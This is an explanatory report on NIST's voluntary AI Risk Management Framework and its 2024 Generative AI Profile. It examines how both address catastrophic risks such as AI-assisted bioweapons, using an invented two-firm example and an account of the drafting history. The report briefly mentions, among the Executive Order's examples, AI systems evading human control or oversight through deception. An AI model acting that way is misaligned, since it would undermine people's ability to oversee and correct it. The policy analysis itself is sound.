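# NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as the Basis for the 2023 Frontier AI Proposals

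## NIST, its January 2023 framework and why Washington turned to it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, and organisations can follow all or part of it. It is meant for any organisation that designs, builds, deploys or uses AI, whether the system sorts job applications or answers customers' questions. Within months, companies, senators and the White House had made proposals that used the framework as the basis for duties on the few developers whose models might one day contribute to a disaster.

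### An agency that measures and does not regulate

Congress founded NIST in 1901 to fix a weakness in American industry. According to the agency's own history (NIST, 2009), the country's measurement capabilities lagged behind those of Britain and Germany. NIST is now part of the Department of Commerce. It still works on measurement science and produces technical guidance based on it, on subjects from atomic clocks to computer chips.

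In September 2022 testimony, NIST called itself a non-regulatory agency, which means it cannot demand an AI company's documents, fine the company or stop it from releasing a model.

American regulators get their power to make binding rules from Congress. The US-EU High-Level Regulatory Cooperation Forum's *Report on the Use of Voluntary Standards in Support of Regulation* (2009) describes the usual process. Congress first passes an "enabling" statute, which authorizes a body such as the Food and Drug Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency to make rules on a certain subject. The agency then publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone, including foreign governments. It must respond to the significant comments and give reasons for its choices. The final rule has the force of law, so a company may challenge it in court but may not simply decline to follow it. Congress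 has passed no such statute letting NIST make rules for AI developers.

### Standards and regulations

The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* explains how the World Trade Organization distinguishes technical regulations from standards in its agreement on technical barriers to trade, which took effect in 1995. A technical regulation is a mandatory measure that a government imposes, while a standard is voluntary. Both can cover a product's characteristics, how a factory makes it, or its labelling, so the same brake-testing procedure could be a standard in one country and a regulation in another.

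Voluntary standards can be effective when the market enforces them. Makers of home routers follow the 802.11 wireless standards from the engineering body IEEE because few people would buy a router that did not work with their laptop. It is much less clear whether similar pressure pushes AI developers towards good risk management, because customers can see at once that a router has failed to connect but cannot see whether a developer assessed its model for rare dangers.

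Most American standards come from private non-profit bodies. Federal policy favours "voluntary consensus standards", which are developed by organisations with open membership, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals procedure and decisions by consensus. A 1996 law requires federal agencies to use these standards instead of the government's own wherever practical. NIST takes part in hundreds of these organisations but issues few standards itself, among them a set for the government's own computer systems. More often, as it explains in *Documentary Standards*, it publishes guidance and recommendations that others may choose to adopt, and the framework is one of these. People in the policy debate often call it a standard, which does little harm as long as one remembers that NIST, not a private standards committee, had the final say on the text.

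Voluntary guidance can become law, most clearly in building safety. NIST investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center and, later, of the Champlain Towers South apartment block in Surfside, Florida, and it draws recommendations from such investigations. A separate body, the International Code Council, may turn the recommendations into model building codes, and a state legislature may then pass a law that names the code, after which builders have to comply. NIST supplies much of the technical content but regulates nobody. Several of the 2023 proposals for AI followed a shorter version of this route, putting NIST's guidance more or less directly into a law, a contract or a public promise.

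### The order from Congress

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act was part of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2021, which Congress passed over a presidential veto on January 1, 2021, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The resulting section of the U.S. Code gave NIST's director two years to work with other public and private organisations on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems".

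The section also contains a list of what had to go into it:

- standards, guidelines and methods for developing trustworthy systems, for assessing them and for mitigating their risks
- common definitions for a dozen properties, among them safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness and explainability
- case studies of the framework in use
- alignment with international standards, where appropriate
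- existing consensus standards and the best practices of industry
- no requirement to use any particular technology product or service

This text imposes a duty only on NIST. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law, and NIST could not have made the framework compulsory because Congress itself specified that it be voluntary. The list is also broad, which mattered later. It includes safety and security alongside privacy, bias and ethics, but does not single out weapons, mass casualties or loss of human control of a system. Congress was concerned with trustworthy AI in general.

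In the same section, Congress authorised funding for NIST's AI work that rose from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. An authorisation permits spending, but the money has to come from a later appropriations law.

### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST began work on the framework on July 29, 2021, with a formal request for information. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the dates that followed. NIST held the first of three workshops in October 2021 and released a concept paper that December. In March 2022 it issued a first draft and held a second workshop on it. It released the second draft that August and held the third workshop in October. NIST published the final text about 18 months after starting work and 25 days after the second anniversary of the Act.

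NIST says it received about 400 sets of formal comments on drafts of the framework from more than 240 organisations. Its director, Laurie Locascio, said at the launch that the comments came from industry, universities, civil society and government. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also gave extensive input, according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023).

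According to its *Appendix D*, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) should apply to any AI technology, offer "a catalog of outcomes and approaches" rather than uniform requirements, and fit under whatever laws an organisation already has to obey. The framework, which NIST sorted into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, therefore describes good results and largely leaves the method to the reader. A companion Playbook suggests ways to reach those results, and organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, according to NIST's answers to common questions.

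This history is good evidence that a wide range of organisations could accept the text, but weaker evidence that it suits the most capable models. All three workshops and both drafts came before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI* (2023) points out that the work had begun well before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) made headlines. The comments that organisations sent were mostly about a different technology from the one senators had in mind a few months later.

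NIST calls the framework a "living document" and expects to hold a formal review, with outside input, no later than 2028. That work has started early, and in mid-2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that the agency was revising version 1.0. Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST is also introducing the term "super intelligence" into its communications, and its main AI page is already titled *Super intelligence*.

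### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

Two terms from the 2023 debate need a definition, since neither is the framework's own starting point.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. In the spring of 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14. It could write software, summarise contracts and do well on professional exams, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are far behind it now, so each law or proposal has to define the frontier for itself, and the definitions differ.

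Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon built with AI help or from people losing control of an AI system. For example, a small group with no training in biology could get enough practical help from a model to make and release a dangerous pathogen.

NIST's framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which in principle covers an AI-assisted pandemic. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants can compare how many people the system rejects from each group. But there is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability, and the consequences are so large that even a small error in that probability makes a large difference to the estimated risk. A process that works tolerably for hiring software may therefore give a developer very little guidance on pandemic risk.

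### Why the framework was to hand

By March 2023 the new chatbots had drawn attention to the lack of federal AI rules. Without comprehensive legislation, public and private bodies were looking to agencies like NIST for guidance, and to its new framework in particular, as Nextgov reported in *Creating Responsible AI Presents 'Major Technical Challenges,' NIST Official Says* (2023). More than two years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that Congress had still not enacted a law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI.

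The framework was not quite seven weeks old when GPT-4 came out, so it was still current. Congress had ordered it and politicians from both parties welcomed it, which gave it a standing that a think tank's paper or a company's policy lacked. Representatives Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, both sent congratulations to the launch. Industry supported it too, and on the day of release NIST published statements from organisations that had already committed to use or promote it.

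The framework also needed no new agency. Setting up an AI regulator would have taken an enabling statute, staff, and slow rounds of proposed rules and comments, whereas the framework was already on NIST's website. Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science office, made this argument to senators in May 2023, according to Nextgov's *How NIST is helping to guide the government conversation on AI* (2023). She wanted Congress to require federal agencies to use the framework when they design, buy or run AI, and said they could start standardised risk assessments without waiting for further instructions from the White House budget office. Her proposal concerned the government's own use of AI. Applying the framework to companies that train frontier models was a bigger step, and nobody had tested it for that purpose.

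Elham Tabassi, who led the work at NIST, said that guidance of this kind could become "the basis for good policymaking", but she stressed that NIST's efforts were voluntary.

Of these advantages, industry support is probably the least meaningful. The framework launched with no penalties or rewards for adoption, so companies gave up nothing by endorsing it. Their endorsement is weak evidence of how they would react to the same text as a legal requirement enforced by fines.

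Anyone who wanted to apply the framework to frontier models in 2023 had to turn a voluntary document written for general use into a set of duties for a few developers. That meant identifying what developers should already do under the framework, adding what it lacked for the newest models, and giving it force through a law, a contract or a public pledge. Someone would then have to measure whether a model was dangerous and check that its developer had followed the framework. It was also possible that no standard, however well enforced, would be enough for the worst risks.

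The main events of 2023 ran as follows.

- January 26: NIST publishes the framework.
- March 14: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- March 30: NIST issues the first complete version of the Playbook.
- May 16: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposes licences for the most capable models to a Senate subcommittee.
- May 25: Microsoft publishes a plan for governing AI that starts from the framework.
- June 22: The Commerce Department announces a NIST working group on generative AI.
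- July 21: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September 8: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce an outline for a law that includes licensing.
- October 30: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with new AI tasks for NIST; President Trump rescinds it in January 2025.

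## What the framework asks of a developer, and what it says about catastrophic risk

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has two parts. Part 1 explains how an organisation should think about the risks of AI. Part 2 contains the Core, a list of outcomes for the organisation to achieve. The only sentence that mentions catastrophic risk is in Part 1, so a developer working through the Core will not come across it.

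### Risk and trustworthiness

NIST defines risk in terms of probability and consequences but gives no formula for combining them. The usual method is to multiply them to get an expected harm. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance each year of injuring 200 people has an expected harm of two injuries a year, and so does a fault that injures two people every year. A company that deals with hundreds of such faults can rely on the averages. The method is harder to defend for an event that may never happen but would kill a huge number of people if it did, because no period is long enough for the actual harm to settle near the average.

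NIST's framework covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. NIST wants organisations to look for a system's benefits as well as its harms.

The other basic idea in Part 1 is trustworthiness. NIST's reasoning is that a more trustworthy system carries less risk, and it lists seven characteristics of such a system:

- Valid and reliable: the system does the job it is for, and keeps doing it in the conditions where people use it.
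- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out intruders and thieves, and it keeps working or fails gracefully when something unexpected happens.
- Accountable and transparent: people can find out how the developer built the system and who made which decisions, so that they can hold someone responsible.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system produces an output and what the output means for their purpose.
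- Privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity and their control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the developer has dealt with bias in the data, in the computation and in the people who use the results.

The characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST does not rank the characteristics, though it treats validity and reliability as a precondition for the rest. The organisation decides how to balance them, and should be open about its choice and able to justify it. It also uses its own judgement to choose metrics and threshold values.

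This list has no separate heading for catastrophic risk, which falls mostly under safety and security. On safety, NIST asks for the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death, and it recommends simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. The phrase "under defined conditions" suits a factory robot better than a general-purpose model, because the model's developer cannot list the conditions in which millions of people will use it. Deliberate misuse, such as a user asking for help with a pathogen, is covered only by a phrase about resilience to "adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)".

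### The 72 outcomes in the Core

NIST divides the four functions of the Core into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes one outcome, usually in a sentence.

| Function | Subject | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The purposes, users and possible impacts of a particular system | 5 | 18 |
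| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and doing it | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists the idea that documentation is everything as one of its points, and the framework's tables support this. The outcomes in 37 of the 72 subcategories include documenting something, while far fewer concern how safe the system has to be.

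The following example takes an invented company, Alder, through the Core. Alder is training a general-purpose model that may turn out to be very good at biology. NIST advises organisations to put Govern in place first, since it applies to everything else, and expects most to continue with Map, after which they can choose their own order.

Under Govern 1.3, Alder needs a procedure for deciding how much risk management each model gets, based on how much risk the company will accept. The resulting written policy might require a biology test for every model above a certain size. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, so Alder would name the person who signs off a release and record that in a charter or a board minute. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems. For a frontier developer, the inventory is much more useful if it includes models that staff already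 use but the public cannot, though NIST does not specify this. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team should inform these decisions. That provision may not survive the current revision, since the White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023).

Map is harder for Alder than for the maker of a hiring tool. Under Map 1.1, a developer records its system's intended purposes, its users and the settings in which they will use it. The maker of the hiring tool can fit that on a page, but Alder's model has no short list of purposes. Under Map 1.5, the company sets and documents its risk tolerance, which could be a number, such as a maximum expected loss of life, or a description in words. Under Map 5.1, it estimates the likelihood and magnitude of every impact it has identified. NIST suggests basing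 the estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. Alder could find plenty of incident reports about fraudulent emails, but for an AI-assisted pandemic it would have to rely on its own tests and the opinions of biologists. At the end of Map, NIST expects a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.

Under Measure 1.1, Alder writes a test plan. It chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and lists the risks that it will not or cannot measure. For the regular assessments under Measure 1.3, NIST accepts internal experts who did not build the system "and/or" independent assessors, so Alder can use staff from another team. Under Measure 2.6, which comes closest to a pass mark, the developer has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk does not exceed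 the tolerance. This should lead to a safety report that compares the test results with the tolerance Alder wrote down under Map 1.5. If Alder stated its tolerance in lives and its biology test produces a percentage of correct answers, someone has to convert one into the other, and NIST offers no method for this.

Under Manage 1.1, Alder determines whether the model does what it was built to do and whether development or deployment should proceed. Under Manage 1.3, it plans its response to each high-priority risk, which can be to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. Manage 1.4 asks for a record of the remaining risks to customers who build on the model and to end users, but most of the people who would die in a pandemic belong to neither group. Manage 2.4 requires a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people responsible for doing it.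 Alder could write such a procedure for a model on its own servers, but it could not recall a model that had been released for anyone to download.

By this point Alder has a policy, a risk register, a test plan, a safety report and a signed release decision. Many companies had much less in January 2023, and an outsider who could read these documents would learn a lot about how Alder reached its decision. But the 72 subcategories offer little basis for judging whether the decision was right, beyond a comparison with Alder's own risk tolerance.

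NIST was fairly open about these limits. It wrote that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives, and that measuring whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy was future work. It also does not certify that anyone follows the framework. In January 2023 there was therefore no evidence that a developer with all 72 outcomes in place would have a safer model than one without them.

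### The stop clause and risk tolerance

The framework's most useful sentence on catastrophic risk is in section 1.2.3, on setting priorities among risks. NIST writes there that when a system has "unacceptable negative risk levels", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". Because the sentence covers development as well as deployment, it could apply to a training run long before the developer has anything to sell.

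In section 1.2.2, NIST explains that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Organisations should follow any tolerance set by laws, industry norms or existing guidelines, and define a reasonable one themselves where none exists. In early 2023, there was no federal AI law to set a tolerance for frontier developers.

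Letting developers choose their own risk tolerance takes away much of the stop clause's force. The clause applies when risk is unacceptable, and if no law defines what is acceptable, the developer decides. A company with a high tolerance will rarely find its risks unacceptable. The company also judges when it has managed the risks well enough to start again, and under Manage 1.3, accepting a risk counts as a way of responding to it.

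On a stricter reading, a developer may not accept catastrophic risks however high its tolerance, because NIST lists their presence as an example of an unacceptable risk level. This is probably the more natural reading grammatically, but it is unclear when a catastrophic risk counts as "present". The probability that a capable model contributes to a disaster is never exactly zero, so if any probability above zero counts, every frontier developer should have stopped long ago. If only probabilities above some level count, someone has to choose that level. NIST does not give one, so the choice falls to the developer.

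The stop clause still has value in extreme cases. If tests showed that a model could reliably guide an untrained person through making a deadly virus, any reasonable risk tolerance would rule out continuing, and a company that went ahead could hardly claim to be following the framework. For models between that case and a harmless one, the clause does little to settle whether work should stop. NIST wrote that work "should cease", but even Tech Policy Press, though sympathetic to the framework, wrote only that stopping "may be more appropriate" than trying to reduce the risk.

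NIST's definition of tolerance also fits some risks much better than others. A company that builds a factory on a flood plain is ready to bear a risk to its own money, but a company that releases a model with some chance of helping to start a pandemic is mostly deciding what risk other people will bear. A reviewer at the consultancy Avanade raised a related problem in notes on the first draft, which NIST published. The draft recommended that organisations manage AI risk together with their other business risks, and the reviewer expected this to push companies towards protecting their own assets ahead of users and the public. The final text still recommends managing these risks together.

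### An invented example of two firms

The effect of leaving tolerance open is easiest to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose that, without any new model, the chance of a certain kind of engineered pandemic is 1 in 100,000 each year, and that the pandemic would kill a million people. A new model would make the pathogen easier to produce and raise the chance to 3 in 100,000. The expected deaths are:

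- without the model: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 a year
- with the model: 1,000,000 × 3/100,000 = 30 a year
- added by the model: 20 a year

Alder has written under Map 1.5 that it will tolerate up to 50 added deaths a year in expectation. It estimates 20 for its model, records that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and releases the model. A second firm, Birch, has developed an identical model and reached the same estimate, but it tolerates only 1 added death a year, so it finds the risk unacceptable and stops. Both firms have documented a tolerance, estimated likelihood and magnitude, compared the result with the tolerance, and made a decision at executive level. Both conform to the framework, but the public is still exposed to the model because Alder released it.

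NIST asks for a "reasonable" risk tolerance but gives no test of what is reasonable, and nothing in the framework requires anyone outside the company to approve the tolerance it sets. Someone could still object that no reasonable company would accept 50 expected deaths a year among people who never agreed to the risk. On the stricter reading of the stop clause, Alder should have stopped too, because an event that kills a million people is plainly catastrophic. Alder would answer that an added chance of 2 in 100,000 is too small for the risk to count as "present", and the text does not settle which reading is right.

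Separate tolerances also don't limit the total risk to society. If five firms like Alder each release a model that adds 20 expected deaths a year, and the effects add up, the total is 100. That is twice what any of the firms was willing to accept, yet none has exceeded its own limit.

The estimate itself may be the weakest part. If the true chance after release were 10 in 100,000, the model would add 90 expected deaths and even Alder should stop. But 3 in 100,000 means one pandemic in about 33,000 years and 10 in 100,000 means one in 10,000, so Alder could not use past events to determine which figure was right and would have to rely on expert guesses to choose between release and cancellation.

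### The measurement problems that NIST admits

In section 1.2.1, NIST lists seven difficulties in measuring such risks, and all of them apply to Alder. It does not claim that organisations can measure these risks well.

Several difficulties in measuring risk come from how other companies use a model. Alder's customers may build products on it and measure risk differently, and either side may not disclose its methods. Risk also changes over a system's life, so a test halfway through training can give a different result from one a year after release. NIST also warns that laboratory results may not match real use. A model that scores well on virology questions may or may not be much help to someone working with real equipment.

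NIST also reports a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk, and warns that people can oversimplify metrics or game them. Some risks emerge only after a system is in use, and organisations have to find them before they can measure them. Many systems are hard to inspect because nobody can explain how they work or because the developer has documented them poorly. Measuring risk often requires comparison with a human baseline, which NIST notes is difficult to do systematically. To say that Alder's model adds to the danger, one has to know how far the same person would get with a library and a search engine.

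In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST says it is harder to predict how the "emergent properties" of large pre-trained models will fail. These are abilities or behaviours that the developer did not plan. NIST also lists the "challenging risks related to generative AI" among those that earlier guidance could not deal with. Version 1.0 has little on them either, and NIST later wrote a separate profile for generative AI.

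NIST adds that a failure to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or low. So neither Alder nor its critics may treat an inconclusive biology test as proof of safety or danger. In the meantime, Alder can list the risk as one it cannot measure under Measure 1.1 of the Core, and under Measure 3.2 it considers ways of tracking risks that have no metric yet. These are sensible habits, but they also allow a developer to conform to the framework while knowing almost nothing about the size of its worst risk, unless it takes seriously the demand in Measure 2.6 to demonstrate safety before deployment.

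NIST acknowledges that if organisations cannot work out what risk tolerance to specify, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts. It gives no example, but an AI-assisted pandemic fits the description well. The Avanade reviewer, commenting on a similar passage in the second draft, thought simple guidance on setting a tolerance would be more helpful. The final text doesn't include such guidance.

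### How catastrophic risk entered the text

NIST's first draft, released on March 17, 2022, contained neither the stop clause nor the word "catastrophic". It did include a precursor to the clause in a passage on thresholds, where NIST wrote that some systems might present unacceptable risks, and that the question in those cases was whether anyone should build or deploy the system "at all". In the same passage, NIST left the thresholds to system owners, industries, communities and regulators.

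The first draft also included, as an outcome under Map, that the system's benefits outweigh its risks. NIST added that, ideally, an independent third party or experts who had not built the system should evaluate this. In version 1.0, the developer examines and documents benefits and costs, but no subcategory requires the benefits to be greater.

Several researchers wanted the framework to cover extreme risks more fully. In its comments on the first draft, GovAI, a non-profit research organisation in Oxford, asked NIST to put more emphasis on risks with low probability and high impact, "especially catastrophic risks to society". It also wanted misuse to be a separate characteristic, but NIST did not adopt this.

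In June 2022, Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, all affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, went further and wrote draft guidance themselves in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They argued that NIST's general procedures for assessing and reducing risk might leave out the factors that lead to catastrophe. They therefore wrote passages that NIST could easily put into version 1.0, and suggested that organisations could use the same material alongside the framework if NIST did not. The paper also covered issues for a roadmap of later versions. They wanted developers to look beyond a system's intended uses and identify how people might misuse or abuse it. They also warned that a system can meet the literal goal its designers gave it and still cause harm, as when a recommendation algorithm learns to hold people's attention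 by showing them extremist content.

The stop clause appeared two months later, in the second draft, dated August 18. Given the timing, the paper may have had some influence, but the clause could equally have come from NIST's own question about whether to build some systems at all, or from other comments.

The four authors and a colleague, Mark Nitzberg, then defended the new sentence in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), dated September 28. They asked NIST to keep it and argued that it had precedent in the agency's own guide to risk assessment in information security, which already included criteria for rating an impact as a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society. They did not ask NIST to set a risk tolerance, because they accepted that it would depend on context, including regulation. Their proposal therefore left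 open the gap between Alder and Birch.

NIST kept the sentence but changed its wording:

- It moved the sentence out of the subsection on risk tolerance and into the next one, on priorities.
- "In some cases" became "In cases", which makes the advice firmer.
- The clause had applied to systems with "the highest risk" and now applies to those with "unacceptable negative risk levels". Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on somebody's tolerance.
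- The developer had been able to resume once it had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks, and now it has to have them "sufficiently managed". Mitigating a risk means making it smaller, while managing it can include accepting it.

Overall, these changes probably weakened the clause for frontier models, because its trigger and end point now both depend more on the developer's judgement. NIST may simply have wanted the terms to match the rest of the document.

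The Berkeley letter had a clearer effect on other passages. The second draft had implied that a developer might demonstrate safety only after deployment. The researchers suggested referring to the product "to be deployed", and Measure 2.6 now refers to the system "to be deployed". The final text also mentions abuse and misuse under resilience, as they proposed, and includes a sentence on tracking emergent risks that follows their wording almost exactly. They also objected to singular phrases such as "intended purpose", because a general-purpose model like GPT-3 has many uses, and Map 1.1 now has "purposes".

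One objection only partly succeeded. The first draft asked organisations to plan responses to all the risks they had listed, and the second narrowed this to "the most significant risks". The letter argued that organisations should decide how to address every risk they identify, even if they decide to accept it. Under Measure 1.1, developers now start by measuring the most significant risks and have to document those they leave unmeasured. But Manage 1.3 still calls for response plans only for risks "deemed high priority". Under Manage 1.2, that priority depends partly on likelihood and the available methods, so a developer could rank a very unlikely pandemic with no known remedy below a common nuisance such as spam, and have no plan for it.

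## Adding guidance for generative and frontier models: the 2023 working group and its results

Under the framework, Alder sets a risk tolerance for its biology-capable model and tests the model against it. NIST had written almost nothing about what such a test should contain or which result should stop a release. In June 2023 it began work on a profile, a companion document that would apply the framework to generative AI. The finished profile, which took 400 days, gives a developer many more things to test and discuss but doesn't set limits that the results must stay within.

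### Volunteers and four themes

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Public Working Group on Generative AI on June 22, 2023, the same week President Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco. NIST wanted volunteers with technical expertise from companies and the public sector, and gave them until July 9 to sign up. Members worked together online, and NIST said they could choose whether to help write the profile.

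NIST gave the group three sets of tasks. In the short term, it would gather views on how to use the framework when developing generative AI, to inform the profile. In the medium term, it would support NIST's work on testing, including NIST's part in a public event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. The long-term task was about benefits, and Nextgov's *NIST launches new working group to tackle AI risks* gave public health and the environment as examples. The plan did not mention frontier developers or catastrophic risk.

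NIST later put the membership at more than 2,500, far too many people to draft a document together. It limited the group to four themes: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance, which means tracing where a text or image came from and whether AI produced it. NIST published the group's conclusions mainly as a summary in an appendix to the profile.

The themes greatly affected the final profile, which contains 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. About 70 are tagged for information integrity, which covers disinformation and deepfakes, and 31 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The balance would probably have been different if dangerous capabilities had been one of the four themes.

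### The executive order and its deadline

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, about four months after the group started work. Section 4.1 required the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI within 270 days. NIST was already writing one, so the order mainly added a deadline. NIST published the final profile on the deadline, July 26, 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* called this a "down-to-the-wire rollout".

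The profile was one of four drafts on which NIST requested comments as part of its work under the order. The others were a guide to secure software development for generative AI, a plan for promoting AI standards abroad, and a survey of techniques for labelling synthetic content. The order also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These were to include guidance on the safety of "dual-use foundation models".

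That term was the order's version of a frontier model. It meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, in a way that enables powerful cyberattacks
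- evading human control or oversight through deception

NIST quoted this definition in a footnote to the profile, but stopped after the phrase about many contexts and left out the part about dangerous tasks. This small omission fits the rest of the document, which NIST wrote for everyone who builds or uses generative AI.

### The April 2024 draft and the final text

NIST released the draft profile on April 29, 2024, and presented it as its response to the order's instruction. Comments were due by June 2. The draft identified 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI*. The final text, released just under three months after the draft, also has 12 risks but about half as many actions.

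The weapons entry became slightly broader between the draft and the final version. The National Law Review gives the draft title as "CBRN Information", and the draft description began with lowered barriers to entry. The final title is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the description now includes "design capabilities" as well as information. This matters for specialised AI tools that propose new molecules or proteins, because they might help an expert produce something new, beyond the known methods a chatbot might explain to a novice.

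These are the 12 risks in the final profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which has the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* and the number AI 600-1:

1. CBRN information or capabilities.
2. Confabulation: confident statements that are false.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it.
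5. Environmental impacts, mostly from the energy that training and use require.
6. Harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: people trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
8. Information integrity: misinformation and disinformation on a large scale.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the AI system itself.
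10. Intellectual property.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children.
12. Value chain: faults that enter through other companies' data, models or software.

The profile omits loss of human control, although the order had listed it among its three examples. NIST's general reason was that it limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. This rule is reasonable for a measurement agency but poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because the aim there is to act before a disaster provides evidence.

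NIST also applied the rule unevenly. The CBRN entry opens with "In the future", and NIST concedes that existing tools lack some of the capabilities the entry describes.

### The CBRN entry and its 31 actions

NIST's July 2024 assessment of the weapons risk was fairly calm. It wrote that much of the relevant knowledge was already public, but that language models could help people without scientific training analyse and combine it. Recent research had found that models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine provides, and an attacker would still need expertise, materials and facilities. NIST concluded that the effect of AI would depend on what holds attackers back. A better chatbot would matter a great deal if they lack information, but less if they lack laboratory skill or access to a pathogen.

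NIST then spread the 31 CBRN actions across the framework's four functions. They fall into the following groups.

| Subject | Actions | Example | Limit on risk that NIST sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance, thresholds and stopping | 7 | Set minimum thresholds for approving deployment | None; the organisation chooses |
| Testing and evaluation | 11 | Write a test plan before developing a highly capable model | None |
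| Consulting experts and the public | 5 | Involve national security professionals | None |
| Training data | 3 | Review the data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate | None |
| Rules of use and monitoring | 4 | Monitor the system after release | None |
| Whistleblowers | 1 | Protect staff who report a well-founded danger to the public | None |

Only one of the 31 actions, GV-1.3-002, tells organisations to establish thresholds, which should be minimums "for performance or assurance criteria" that they use when deciding whether to deploy a system. NIST suggests no criteria or threshold values for biology, such as a minimum score on a virology test or a minimum success rate for novices in a laboratory.

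Four more actions rely on a risk tolerance that the organisation sets for itself. The organisation identifies illegal uses that exceed this tolerance, compares the system's outputs with it, uses it to decide when to retrain or withdraw a model, and re-evaluates it in light of unacceptable risks. The two remaining actions in the first group are to list factors for sorting systems into risk tiers and to plan how to halt "development or deployment" of a system whose risk is unacceptable. The halting plan is a useful addition because a company that has worked out in advance how to stop a training run is more likely to do it, but NIST still leaves the company to decide when to use the plan.

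The action on re-evaluating tolerance also adapts the framework's stop clause. The framework's example of an unacceptable risk was that "catastrophic risks are present", while the profile's is that "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is stricter in one respect, because the risk no longer has to be "present", the word Alder could argue about. But the profile's instruction is to reconsider a tolerance, whereas the framework said that development should cease.

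Most of the other actions cover a topic without setting a specific standard. A developer should verify that its system "properly" handles requests for help with creating weapons, but NIST does not say whether one harmful answer in a thousand attempts would be proper. The developer should also take "reasonable" measures to review training data. It should obtain independent evaluations in proportion to the risks it has identified, so a company that identifies a small risk needs only a small evaluation.

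The profile also has no actions for some of the framework's most important subcategories. It covers 49 of the 72, and NIST said it might add others later. The 23 it leaves out include Map 1.5, where a developer sets its risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, where it decides whether to proceed.

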